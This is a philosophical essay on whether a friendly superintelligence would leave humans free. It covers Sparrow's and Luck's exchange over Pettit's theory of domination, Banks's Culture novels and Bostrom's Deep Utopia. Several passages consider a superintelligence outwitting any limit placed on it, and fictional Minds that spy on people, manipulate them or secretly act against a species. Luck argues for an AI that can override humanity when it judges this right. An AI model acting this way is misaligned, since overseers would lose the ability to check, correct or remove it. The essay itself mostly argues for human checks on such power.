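In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that computers might one day take control, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Most people who worry about this want to improve the luck by working out how to build a superintelligence that would care about humans. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that the lucky outcome is itself a bad one. Given Pettit's theory, his argument is short:

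1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free under a power that can interfere in her choices whenever it likes, even if it never does.
3. A superintelligence would have such a power over everyone, because it could outwit any attempt to limit it.
4. Friendliness affects what a superintelligence wants to do and leaves its power as it was.
5. People should therefore not want a superintelligence to exist, even a friendly one.

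A dog may have the run of the house and a better life than most dogs, but only as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow thinks that people in the same position under a superintelligence would start to behave like dogs. They would try to please the machine and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react. He expects many women and employees to recognise the situation, because somebody already has that kind of power over them.

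Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the claim that a superintelligence could outwit any limit, which he takes from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and calls an article of faith in their field. The argument is effective against people who work on friendly AI because they expect that only goodwill could restrain a superintelligence, which is why they do that work. It is less effective against someone who thinks humans could keep a working check on the machine, as designers of guardians with limited authority hope to.

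One reply to Sparrow is that a friendly AI would interfere only in people's interest, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. Even under a power that serves their interests, people remain free only if they could resist it when they disagreed. He cites Pettit's requirement that people be able to contest a decision effectively, through public discussion in which every group can speak for itself. Ruth can tell her guardian that she disagrees, but she has no way to make her disagreement affect what it does.

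A more careful designer might have the AI ask people what they want, listen to their deliberations and carry out their decisions, with humans as the legislature and the AI as the executive. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for reaching goals that people have set. But he thinks a government leaves its citizens free only when it is "hostage to reason". It must justify itself in terms they accept, and it must lose its power if it fails to convince them, because they can ultimately overthrow it. A superintelligence could consult people and justify each decision to their satisfaction, but they could not remove it if they stopped being satisfied.

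Sparrow also applies the eyeball test, but less convincingly. He says people could not have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they would not be its equals. But Pettit's test does not require equal talents. A citizen of ordinary ability can look a genius in the eye if the genius has no power over her basic liberties. Ruth fails the test because there is no check on her guardian. The guardian's superior intelligence matters only because it makes a check so hard to build.

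### An AI that can never want to harm anyone

Some people who work on friendly AI want a guarantee that the AI will never turn against humanity, because it starts out wanting to serve people and never wants to change. Sparrow admits that such an AI pushes republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but he thinks it would still dominate people. It could harm them if it wanted to, and republicans judge rulers by what they can do, whatever their motives.

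That answer is too quick if the machine is unable to want such a thing. A man with a severe phobia of snakes is strong enough to pick one up, and would if he chose to, but he cannot bring himself to choose it. It seems wrong to say that he can pick up the snake. Pettit's theory leaves some room for this kind of incapacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote in 2012 that only outside forces reduce domination, unless something inside the powerful party disables that party as a deep-seated neurosis would. Good character does not count, because a kind master could still act unkindly. An engineered inability to want harm looks more like the phobia than like kindness.

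Sparrow seems to agree. He writes that human freedom would require an AI that could not act against humanity's interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to. So he distinguishes an AI that will always be kind from one that cannot be unkind, and only the second would leave people free. Ruth could not tell the two apart by watching them, because both would always treat her well.

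He gives three reasons to doubt that engineers could build a superintelligence that leaves people free. A being with hardwired limits on its desires might not be a real agent, and so might not be genuinely intelligent. Even if such limits are possible in principle, humans probably could not impose them on a superintelligence. And a machine with fixed motives would also have a fixed idea of what is good for people, which might be mistaken or might come to differ from people's own views.

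The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that most people are incapable of wanting to torture an innocent child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them any less agents. A superintelligence might need many more such limits than a decent human has, but it isn't clear why the number should matter. The other two doubts are more serious, and they conflict in a way that makes the engineering harder, because the more firmly the builders fix the machine's motives, the less anyone can do about a mistake in them.

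Better engineering would not remove a further difficulty. Pettit's definition is about interference, and an AI that can never want to harm Ruth may still want to interfere with her, for example by cancelling her year in Lisbon for her own good. Luck quotes Pettit calling this kind of paternalism "an exemplar of domination", because the helper acts on his own interpretation of the other person's interests and discounts hers. To free Ruth by design alone, the engineers would have to make the guardian unable to override her choices unless she had some control over it. They would also have to give up any private means of changing the design back, or Ruth would be at their mercy instead of the guardian's.

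A guardian that could never override people would also be unable to stop them from doing terrible things.

### If God would dominate us too

Luck explains that if even a friendly superintelligence would be a bad outcome, people can decide against building a superintelligence without knowing how likely it is to be friendly. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because they will most likely arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds.

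Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. If people should want to be free, and so should not want anything to dominate them, then they should not want God to exist. He means a minimal God like the one the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes, who is all-powerful, all-knowing and free of irrational influences, and therefore perfectly good. On Sparrow's argument, this God would dominate people even if he never intervened in the world, because he could.

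Sparrow's answers to the defenders of friendly AI apply equally to the defenders of God. God would interfere only for good reasons, but so would a benevolent dictator. He might consult people before acting, but they could not overthrow him if they disliked the result. He cannot want anything immoral, but believers don't usually think this makes him less of an agent. And nobody could face God as an equal. Anyone who finds Sparrow convincing but would still like God to exist has to give up one of Sparrow's premises.

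That is difficult for religious readers, but a consistent republican can accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. His attitude shows that the conclusion is not absurd, though he was not making Pettit's argument. Luck also notes that Pettit himself wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could keep a republic free of domination. Luck allows that this may have been a rhetorical way of saying that humans are hard to trust with power.

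Swinburne's God is good by definition, and nobody has to decide whether to create him. But a company or a government would have to build a superintelligence, and it might fail to make it good. A person can therefore hope that a perfectly good God exists and still oppose building an AI with God's powers.

### Two futures and "optimal" freedom

Luck's own solution is to deny that people should want to be as free as possible. He describes two futures in which humanity has a friendly superintelligence. In both, the technologies it helps people create lead them into extreme decadence despite its efforts. People grow afraid of losing their luxury and decide to strike first at any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to having one. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against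 those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack before it begins.

The future in which the AI steps in is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it. Luck concludes that people should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate them for the right reasons, which he calls being optimally free. The right kind of dominator would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to interfere when that was right. It would not use that power for every wrong, because interfering reduces people's freedom. It would stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child a little too harshly.

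Luck also uses the example of parents to make the idea seem less strange, citing Anca Gheaus. She argued in 2021 that removing parents' power to act against their children's interests with impunity would also destroy things that matter more, such as adequate care and intimacy. Gheaus still thinks parents should raise their children under the least dominating arrangement available.

Unlike Ruth, children cannot yet run their own lives, and Luck admits that this may justify a power over them that nobody should have over adults. He mentions the possible argument that humans are to a superintelligence as children are to adults, but he does not make it himself. Childhood also ends, and in most countries a court can take a child away from a violent parent. Pettit has said that even loving parents dominate their children in a state of nature, where no law protects the child. Laws against abuse reduce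 that domination without abolishing the family. So the comparison supports giving a guardian power over people who need its care, but it also supports placing the guardian under a higher authority, which a superintelligence would not have.

Some philosophers of care reject Pettit's description of the family. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eva Feder Kittay thinks unequal power over a dependent person becomes domination only when someone abuses it. If she is right, a guardian that cared for Ruth and never abused its position would not dominate her. Luck instead accepts that the guardian dominates her and asks whether that is always bad.

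For this reason Luck's paper only partly rebuts Sparrow. They largely agree about whether people under a friendly superintelligence would be free. Luck finds no escape from domination in Sparrow's arguments, and he ends by hoping that he would not begrudge such an AI its existence "despite the loss of freedom that might result". He rebuts the inference that people should not want the AI because they would lose their freedom. Even there they are closer than they seem, because Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists that they should see it as a threat and that the benefits would have to be spectacular.

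The story of the two futures shows that people should sometimes want a power that can stop them, but not that the power must be unchecked. Human states stop people from attacking their neighbours, and republicans don't object as long as citizens control the state. Luck might answer that a check in human hands is useless when humanity as a whole has gone bad, as it has in his story. But his argument depends on comparing an AI that can override humans for any reason it judges good with one that can never override them. An AI that could block an attack on another civilisation but had no power over Ruth's travel plans would have saved the aliens equally well. The example therefore justifies a much narrower power than the one Sparrow fears.

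Optimal freedom also depends on having the right kind of dominator, and people would have to know they had one. In *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how a super-intelligent AI works and even more problematic if they don't. Without that understanding, people cannot tell the right dominator from a wrong one that is behaving well for now. Even if they understand the AI and have good grounds to trust it, as they may, they still cannot remove it if those grounds disappear. Luck says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

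### Is unfreedom only the risk of interference?

Sparrow and Luck both assume Pettit's theory, but many philosophers of freedom do not. Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), hold that other people make a person unfree to do something only by preventing her from doing it. On their view, her overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions she could carry out and how likely it is that someone would prevent them. A master's unused power therefore reduces his slave's freedom only to the extent that it makes prevention more likely. It usually makes prevention much more likely, since even a lenient master will probably punish a slave who disobeys him in public and then tries to leave.

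Kramer argues against the republicans with the example of a gentle giant who could overpower everyone around him but has no inclination to do so. It is hard to believe that his neighbours lose their freedom when he moves in. Ian Shapiro's example is a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children, but everybody knows that he only beats up black children. If capacity is all that matters, he dominates the white children just as much. That seems wrong, and the two groups seem to differ in how likely he is to attack them.

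On this view, Ruth's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere with her. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand each year that her guardian will stop her from doing something she cares about. Over forty years, the chance that it does so at least once is about 4 per cent. Without a guardian, she would face far greater risks from employers, landlords and thieves. If the guardian has removed those risks, she is freer on this measure than she was before it came.

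Pettit replies in the 2026 paper that the likelihood of interference and the power to interfere are separate reasons for concern. Suppose that Ruth's nursery has the same one-in-a-thousand chance each year of being lost to a flood. The two risks are equal, but only the guardian's requires her to stay on good terms with someone. However unlikely the guardian is to interfere, she still has reason to worry because everything she does depends on its continued permission.

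He had also argued, around 2011, that freedom cannot simply be the absence of probable interference, because then a person could become freer by flattering whoever has power over her. Feminist philosophers have made the related point that if domination required actual or attempted interference, a wife who kept her husband from interfering by ingratiating herself with him would count as undominated.

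Carter and Kramer reply that flattery may get Ruth to Lisbon, but she still cannot count on both going there and criticising the guardian, and they count the loss of that combination as a loss of freedom. Both they and Pettit can therefore explain what is wrong with having to please a human master. They disagree about a guardian that would not care whether Ruth insulted it and would certainly let her do whatever she liked. Carter and Kramer would find almost no unfreedom there, while Pettit would say the guardian had as much power over her as before.

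Neither side can prove the other wrong about this case. But the probability view depends on estimating how the guardian will behave, and six good years, or even sixty, are not enough for a reliable estimate when the guardian understands people better than they understand it. A check would give Ruth some protection even if her estimate was wrong, which is a strong practical reason to want one whichever theory of freedom is correct.

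### Could any society remove every unchecked power?

Other critics accept Pettit's idea of domination but argue that it condemns every possible society, because any large enough group could gang up on any individual. Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem in 2011. Thomas Simpson pressed it further in 2017, and Niko Kolodny took it up in *The Pecking Order* (2023). Kolodny asks what would happen if everyone else in the world decided to encroach on you. You couldn't resist, so by republican standards everyone else already dominates you. If nobody can escape domination, it makes little sense to complain that a superintelligence would bring it about.

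Pettit answers that this confuses the possibility *that* a group will form which could interfere with Ruth with the possibility *for* an existing agent to interfere with her. Her neighbours in the village could all turn up with torches, but they have not organised, and none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. They are only a possible dominator, and how much she should worry depends on how likely they are to become a real one. By contrast, suppose she walked into a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knew that the others would back him if he told her to leave. They can already act together, so they dominate her even before anyone speaks.

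Kolodny objects that people's ignorance of a power they share is hardly an outside constraint on it, and that they will probably discover it eventually. Pettit agrees that they may. He thinks this makes future domination likely, but doesn't mean that anyone is being dominated now.

Simpson and Kolodny raise a harder version of the problem for democracies. Republicans want the people to be able to check the state, but a people strong enough to do that is also strong enough to crush any one citizen, even if only by standing aside while the state does it. Pettit replies that a people can check a government without being the kind of agent that makes new plans as it goes along. It acts more like a team of lifeguards with a fixed drill for each emergency. Its constitution provides drills for voting a government out, taking it to court and protesting in the streets, but none for persecuting Ruth.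 Similarly, drivers who all keep to the rules of the road can together avoid collisions, but that doesn't give them a way to organise an attack on cyclists.

This works for a loose crowd of citizens, but it is less convincing for a resentful majority with a party and newspapers. Pettit concedes that a people might stretch its democratic procedures to turn on some of its members, and he thinks this is worth worrying about in proportion to its probability. So for dangers of this kind, he weighs probabilities much as his critics do.

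None of this clears the superintelligence of the charge of domination. It does not have to gather allies or wait for a drill, because it makes its own plans, knows what it can do and already exists. Even if Pettit's distinctions only partly answer the charge that domination is everywhere in ordinary societies, Ruth's guardian counts as dominating under every one of them. A critic can still say, correctly, that a world without the guardian would also contain unchecked powers, some of them cruel, but that argument is only about how much domination people would have to put up with.

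Pettit's remedies for domination by the state suggest what Ruth would need. He worries about a state that can force people to stay within its borders, single out individuals instead of treating like cases alike, or choose its laws regardless of what citizens think. He recommends a right to leave, independent courts, elections and the right to contest decisions in public. Citizens will still lose some arguments, but he says they have enough control if the losers have good reason to think the result was just tough luck rather than the effect of anyone's ill will towards them.

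Suppose a new drug is scarce and the guardian gives it to another patient instead of Ruth. She has been unlucky if a public procedure that she helps to control would have given that patient the drug regardless of what the guardian thought of her. If the guardian alone decided, it may have decided fairly, but her only evidence of that is what the guardian tells her.

### A guardian that never interferes

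Kolodny argues that the deeper complaint about masters concerns subordination, or having to stand as an inferior to another person, rather than their power as such. As Pettit describes the view, someone with greater power subordinates another only if he exercises the power, endorses having it, or has the other person's submission. Pettit's example is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. On this view, if Torvald were entirely well disposed towards his wife and regretted the power the law gave him over her, her subordination could disappear even if the law stayed the same. Pettit thinks she would still need the law to change. Kolodny also holds that only natural, individual persons can subordinate anyone. On a strict reading, then, a superintelligence could never do so, although the people who owned or instructed it could.

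If Ruth lived to ninety and her guardian never interfered with her, Sparrow would say she had lived as a well-treated pet. Pettit would say she was unfree if nothing but the guardian's own will had held it back. If its design had made it unable to interfere, Pettit's remark about neuroses suggests that he might call her free. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely interference had been all along, since a power can go unused by chance. If it had never been likely, they would say the guardian had taken away little or none of her freedom.

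Luck would not value the guardian's restraint for its own sake. If Ruth had planned an atrocity, he would have wanted the guardian to stop her, and he would accept that its power to do so made her somewhat less free. Simpson could say that everyone lives under some unchecked power, so the guardian's existence alone does not make Ruth's situation unusual.

Kolodny's answer would depend partly on how Ruth behaved, because he counts gratitude to someone for choosing not to use their power as a form of submission. If Ruth thanked her guardian every birthday for leaving her alone, and the guardian were human, Kolodny would have reason to say that she had been the guardian's inferior all those years.

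## Banks's Culture, a society run by benevolent machines

Ruth never agreed to her guardian's power, and she cannot vote on what it does or move out of its reach. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined people living on better terms with far more powerful machines. His novels about the Culture, beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), describe a civilisation of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its starships and many of its habitats. They generally like the humans, who can vote and are free to leave.

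Banks would gladly have lived in the Culture, which he called "my secular heaven" in a remark quoted by the magazine The New Atlantis. But in *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay he posted to an internet newsgroup in August 1994, he admitted that the starships don't need humans to run them, and that people on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

### Votes and manners

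Most citizens live on Orbitals, ring-shaped artificial worlds that can each hold perhaps fifty billion people. An AI in the Hub, at the centre of the ring, runs the transport, the factories and the library. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and people work only if they enjoy it. The Culture has no money. *Consider Phlebas* explains that the Culture regards money as a clumsy form of rationing and has more than enough of everything people reasonably ask for.

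If Ruth lived on an Orbital and wanted her district to turn a lawn into an orchard, she could propose a ballot at any time. Everyone with a reasonable claim to be affected, human or machine, would have one vote. If she won, the Hub or another machine would usually carry out the decision. The Culture tries to keep power away from anyone who wants it, and humans would take turns as liaison officers with no real executive power.

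The Culture has no written laws, only manners. Someone who behaves badly stops getting party invitations and may find sarcastic anonymous articles about himself on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. If a parent mistreats a child, people close to the child may supervise its upbringing, usually with a Mind's help and after a small vote.

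Citizens can leave for another civilisation, but they lose access to the Culture's technology. Contact, the branch that deals with other societies, supervises their arrival so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals. It may also interfere later if it sees fit.

### What people can do there

People in the Culture have far more options in private life than we do. Most have glands that release mood-altering drugs on command, without side effects or addiction, and they can switch off pain. Anyone who consistently wants to change sex will do so over about a year. People usually live for 350 to 400 years, mostly in a body like that of someone in their mid-twenties. Some choose to live forever, and others go into storage until more interesting times. At any moment, up to a tenth of the population may be travelling in space. Households take every form, though most people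 live in loosely related groups of mixed ages.

Banks thought that two of these freedoms, changing sex and taking drugs, would also help keep the society fair, because people's choices would reveal their discontent without a vote. If the society treated women worse than men, more people would become men, until the pressure to treat women better grew too strong to ignore. If most people spent their days drugged, everyone could see that something was wrong with ordinary life.

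The second signal is less reliable than the first. A citizen who is angry about a Hub's decision can campaign against it, or she can use her glands to stop being angry. The children of Walden Two also learned to let resentment go, but adults chose that training for them, whereas the Culture's citizens control their own glands. Even so, if enough people calm themselves in private, a bad decision may never come to a vote.

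### Deciding, and being watched

Collective self-government is harder to judge. In the same essay, Banks defends planned economies on condition that citizens play a "continual, intimate and decisive" part in choosing the goals and in designing and carrying out the plans. The Culture's referenda let people choose goals, but machines do most of the planning and the work. The machines also know far more than the voters about where each choice would lead, so a Hub could sway a vote by how it described the options. Banks mentions no court or office that could remove a Hub for ignoring the result. People on starships have less to vote about, though he says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests ask for a detour to watch a supernova.

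Damnjanović (2023), in *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism*, notes that *Excession* (1996) somewhat undermines the idea that everyone concerned takes part in decisions. In that novel, some of the Minds secretly entrap a hostile species. The best evidence for the idea comes from before the Idiran War, the Culture's war with a religious empire, when ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never rejoined. This Peace faction has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, so people who left with their machines apparently kept the technology. Someone who leaves alone has to do without it, which makes the right to leave worth much less to her.

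Privacy in the Culture depends on the Minds choosing to respect it. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero, Gurgeh, tells a foreigner that it is hard to get away with anything because everybody has a terminal, the device through which people talk to the machines. The critic Alan Jacobs writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009) that the Mind of a ship or Orbital monitors every inhabitant to keep them content. Citizens can tell it to stop, and it appears to do so, at least for a time, but they have no independent way to check. One ship in *Excession* breaks a strong taboo by reading people's thoughts without permission. The other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname, but they let it carry on.

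Banks says that an AI with a dangerous personality must choose between redesign, a more limited role and a restricted form of exile, but other machines seem to hold the power to enforce that choice. By Pettit's standard, the humans would still have masters, however kind, unless human votes could bind the Minds even when the Minds disagreed.

### Yudkowsky and the lion in Narnia

Eliezer Yudkowsky would object to the Minds even if they never spied or schemed. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he compares them to Aslan, the talking lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children fight the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, and he has no obvious need of their help. Yudkowsky thinks the story would be better without the lion, because the children could then be its real heroes. The Minds similarly push the Culture's humans out of the leading role.

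He asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and opportunities without the Minds, and expects that many would prefer it. People could then become more intelligent at a pace that suited them, and eventually decide what kind of galaxy to create. The Culture's citizens don't seem to grow in this way. They play very difficult games with no lasting consequences, and they get what they want by asking a Mind, so their own strength has little to do with it. They die after four hundred years, apparently no cleverer than before. Banks does mention people who choose immortality or have their personalities copied into AIs, but these are exceptions, and he doesn't say that any of them grow into Minds.

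Yudkowsky also attacks the Culture's account of why its people's lives are worthwhile. According to *Consider Phlebas*, the "sole justification" for their comfort is the good that Contact does for less advanced civilisations. He answers that a life is either good enough to need no justification, or it ought to change. Rescuing people can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there may be nobody left to rescue. And if a Mind can do the rescuing better and faster, that work is no reason to have humans there.

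He is right about good works, but a defender of the Culture can say that its citizens' lives are good enough. A woman who spends the afternoon swimming with her grandchildren doesn't also need to have saved a planet. In his essay, Banks claims more modestly that people would find a life of pure enjoyment slightly empty and need Contact's work to feel "vicariously useful". That feeling may be mistaken, since most citizens have no part in Contact's work and do little or nothing to help it.

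One reader replied to Yudkowsky that humans need the Minds to protect them from other humans, since people hungry for power and glory have ruined one civilisation after another. The Culture handles such people gently. Most would-be emperors settle for elaborate games, and if one sets off in his own starship to rule a backward planet, Contact follows him and stops him from doing harm. The danger from such people is a good reason to want some protector, but the protector need not also run the factories and answer every question. Yudkowsky also wants a powerful machine, but he hopes the first superintelligence will have no conscious experience, so that it will not be a rival character in the human story. It isn't clear that this would help, since someone whose efforts no longer matter may feel just as redundant beside an unconscious machine.

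The Culture's defenders can also point out that nobody is forced to stay. Banks writes that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory", which largely answers the charge that the Minds hold people captive. But Yudkowsky objects that the Minds overshadow people, and leaving does little to fix that. An emigrant gives up the Culture's medicine and comforts, and Contact can still intervene in her new home.

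Commenting on the essay, the economist Robin Hanson saw little point in a list of Yudkowsky's own wishes, which Hanson thought most people didn't share. Yudkowsky said he didn't know what an argument about ultimate values could offer except images that prompt someone's preferences. Another commenter observed that we call a plumber when a tap breaks and don't worry about our self-reliance. Most people want to hand over some tasks, such as fixing a tap, and keep others, such as deciding whether to go to war. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for the second kind, where people want the decision to be theirs as well as wise.

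### Is the Culture secretly a dystopia?

In the online discussion *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (2025), readers debated an essay that deliberately reads the books against their apparent meaning. Its writer suspects that the Minds have shaped the population. Gurgeh seems odd to his neighbours because he is competitive and not very interested in other people, but he would hardly stand out on Earth. Almost everyone has a small family, though any citizen with a grand plan could presumably raise an army of clones. The writer infers that the Minds control people through altered genes or very subtle propaganda, and that humans are closer to pets than to independent agents.

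The details come from the novels, but the claim of secret control is a guess. Banks says openly that almost everyone carries altered genes. The changes he describes make people healthier, somewhat cleverer and better at enjoying themselves, and he doesn't mention any that make them obedient. He attributes the small families to a convention that each person has one child. A commenter objected that the novels mostly follow secret agents on unusual missions, and so show the Culture only in the way a James Bond film shows England. If so, readers can't conclude much from the absence of ordinary rebels in the novels.

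Marain, the Culture's language, is better evidence. Jacobs points out that the Minds invented it to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh visits a cruel empire and speaks almost nothing but its language, and a drone notices his personality changing. After speaking Marain again for a while, he begins to play the empire's war game in the Culture's style, spreading authority widely across the board. Marain seems to make him a better person, but a lifelong speaker might find some ideas harder to think of and never know which ones. Citizens can learn other languages, as Gurgeh did, and not everyone in the Culture speaks Marain.

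In *Look to Windward* (2000), the Culture has secretly encouraged reform among the Chelgrians, a species with a rigid caste system, and caused a civil war in which billions died. Since the Minds failed to foresee this, Jacobs suggests that they may be good at predicting only people who speak their language and use their drugs. He concedes that Banks may just have been careless.

Scholars' labels for the Culture range from "critical utopia" to "liberal empire". Damnjanović thinks it can be a utopia for its own citizens and an empire towards its neighbours, and argues that the best word for it is communist. She quotes an exchange from *Use of Weapons* (1990) in which an agent says she has orders and her companion reminds her that the Culture has only "agreed-on courses of action". But advice from someone who is nearly always right can be as hard to refuse as an order, and those who follow it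 have less reason to complain afterwards. Damnjanović also asks whether anyone can be sure what motivates the Minds.

The sharpest recent reading is political. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) argue that the novels make it seem normal for politics to end and for superintelligent systems to govern on everyone's behalf. They think this helps explain why technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis admire books by a socialist. They also claim that the Culture holds back the technology of species that resist its machines. Banks says nearly the opposite in his essay, that Contact would rather help other societies develop their own potential than turn them into miniature Cultures. The novels contain enough manipulation to make a reader doubt him, but the general policy of sabotage is the critics' inference.

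Boucher and McAvan also quote Horza, a character in *Consider Phlebas* who fights for the Culture's enemies, as saying "You're ruled by your machines". So Banks knew the objection, but giving it to Horza doesn't mean he agreed with it.

### What remains when nobody needs your help

Citizens of the Culture still find small ways to be useful. Damnjanović quotes a man in *Use of Weapons* who studies alien religions and also cleans tables. The man says his research is never finished, but when he cleans a table he feels he has achieved something, even though a machine could clean it just as well. Banks wrote that people hate to feel exploited but also hate to feel useless.

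The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) takes this problem further in *Deep Utopia*, where he imagines a "post-instrumental" world in which human effort is no longer needed for any practical purpose. Losing paid work would be the smaller change, because even self-improvement could become pointless, as Hammerton (2024) explains in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*. Tiny robots might exercise your muscles while you slept, and a machine might edit a new language into your brain, so Ruth would have no practical reason to study Portuguese.

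Bostrom thinks a good deal would survive. In an interview on Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he began with pleasure, which he believes people dismiss too quickly, and added the appreciation of beauty, truth and goodness. People could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. Golfers don't need the ball to be in the hole, and they could carry it there by hand, but they make using a club part of the goal. There is a similar idea in *Look to Windward*, when a composer asks a Mind whether it could write music as good as his. The Mind says it could, and compares his work to climbing a mountain that other people can reach by aircraft.

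Other people can provide purposes that are less arbitrary. If Ruth's brother wants her to write the speech for his wedding herself, a better speech from a machine won't give him what he wants. Traditions can also provide such purposes, since a family wouldn't be keeping up its tradition if robots performed the rituals. Bostrom expects such "quiet values" to matter more once the urgent problems have gone.

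The wedding speech is a convincing example because her brother's wish is real and only Ruth can satisfy it. Examples in which people create the need on purpose are less convincing. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* describes a scheme in which one person arranges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a difference to somebody. Alexander calls such solutions "a little gimmicky". He also doubts that sport would stay exciting if a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift.

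Hammerton criticizes Bostrom's treatment of meaning. According to a prominent theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in Bostrom's world could no longer do. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. Hammerton finds this plausible, but says Bostrom neither defends it systematically against rival theories nor shows how much pleasure and beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

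Bostrom says his book sets aside the question of how people should govern such a world, but governing might survive as a purpose better than golf. Alexander takes up Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without rescuing machines, where climbers could face real danger. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the machines may save a climber who falls into a crevasse there and shouts that she has changed her mind. A superintelligence could predict how many climbers would die under each rule, but people would still have to settle how much they valued keeping the danger real. If they want the rule to be their own, the machines cannot choose it for them, just as they cannot write Ruth's wedding speech for her. But voting on the rule would give people this purpose only if the machines obeyed the result.

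### What a novel can establish

Fiction can show how a set of institutions might fit together and where they might conflict. Banks's Culture has referenda and a right to leave, but whether these are as democratic and generous as they sound depends on who carries out the results and what an emigrant may take with her. A bare definition of a friendly AI wouldn't raise these questions so clearly. Stories can also help readers find out what they want, and Yudkowsky uses the Culture mainly for that.

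The Minds are kind because Banks wrote them that way, so the Culture is not evidence of how likely a real superintelligence would be to care for people or to honor their requests not to be watched. Banks also chose the humans' characters. He describes them as a species with "no real greed, paranoia, stupidity, fanaticism or bigotry", and he doubted that our own species could ever build anything like the Culture. The novels therefore can't show whether people like us would stay curious and independent under the Minds.

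The gloomier signs in the books need the same caution. Alexander wishes that Bostrom had written a story set in his utopia, and isn't sure that he could write one himself about lives that readers would recognise as happy and meaningful. Jacobs goes too far in suggesting that people about whom no stories can be told would not be people in any sense we recognise. A couple who garden, see their friends and stay fond of each other for fifty years would make a dull novel, but few people would pity them. Banks sent his heroes to places where things go wrong because he needed a plot, so their boredom and restlessness are weak evidence about the trillions who stayed at home.

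## An AI that tops up your earnings, and whether you still steer your life

Banks leaves it unclear how much of a citizen's life depends on her own choices and how much on the Minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Free to Optimize* (2009) raises a similar question with an example about money. An AI that knows your mind and circumstances predicts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. To make sure you have at least $1,000,000, it gives you $250 and goes away. You work exactly as you would have anyway and end up with $1,000,000.

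You seem to have made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself, but if you had been going to spend those years on the sofa, the AI would have foreseen that too and given you the whole million.

Yudkowsky compares this AI with another that hands over $1,000,000 whatever you are going to earn, and then leaves.

| The AI's policy | You work and earn $999,750 | You idle and earn nothing | What your work adds |
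|---|---|---|---|
| Top you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000, including a $250 gift | $1,000,000, all of it a gift | $0 |
| Give everyone $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250 top-up, but more depends on you when you receive it, because every dollar you earn adds to your total. Yudkowsky writes that the more generous AI "constrained your destiny less".

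Governments face a similar choice. A part-time job leaves a claimant no richer if the benefits office cuts her payment by a dollar for every dollar she earns, but it does make her richer if she has a basic income that she keeps whatever she earns. Like the benefits office, the top-up AI gives nothing to people who already earn more than the minimum. If it had expected you to earn $1,200,000, it would have given you nothing and you would have kept all your earnings. It is only below the target that your work makes no difference to your final balance.

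### Holding fixed the gift or the policy

The benefits office waits to see your payslips, whereas the AI pays first, so you could argue that its top-up takes nothing away from you. Once the AI had given you $250, it was not going to give you more. If you had then not worked, you would have had only that $250. Your work therefore made a difference of $999,750, just as it would have after the flat gift.

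The opposing argument keeps the AI's policy fixed instead of its gift. An AI that predicts people so well would not have given only $250 to someone about to idle. Yudkowsky connects this with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one behind. Some people would take both, because nothing they do now can change the contents. Others, including Yudkowsky, would take only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always end up rich. They treat the prediction as linked to their decision. By the same reasoning, a decision to idle comes with a gift of $1,000,000.

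The two sides can agree about everything the AI did and still disagree about what else would have been different if you had idled. If someone has $250 in the bank this morning and is deciding whether to go to work, it makes sense to hold the AI's gift fixed, since she will be poor if she stays at home. If someone looks back and wonders whether working hard made her any richer, it makes sense to hold the AI's policy fixed. Her work made no difference, because an idle neighbor would have finished with the same balance. Whether you steer your life is closer to this second question, because it depends on whether living differently would have led to a different outcome.

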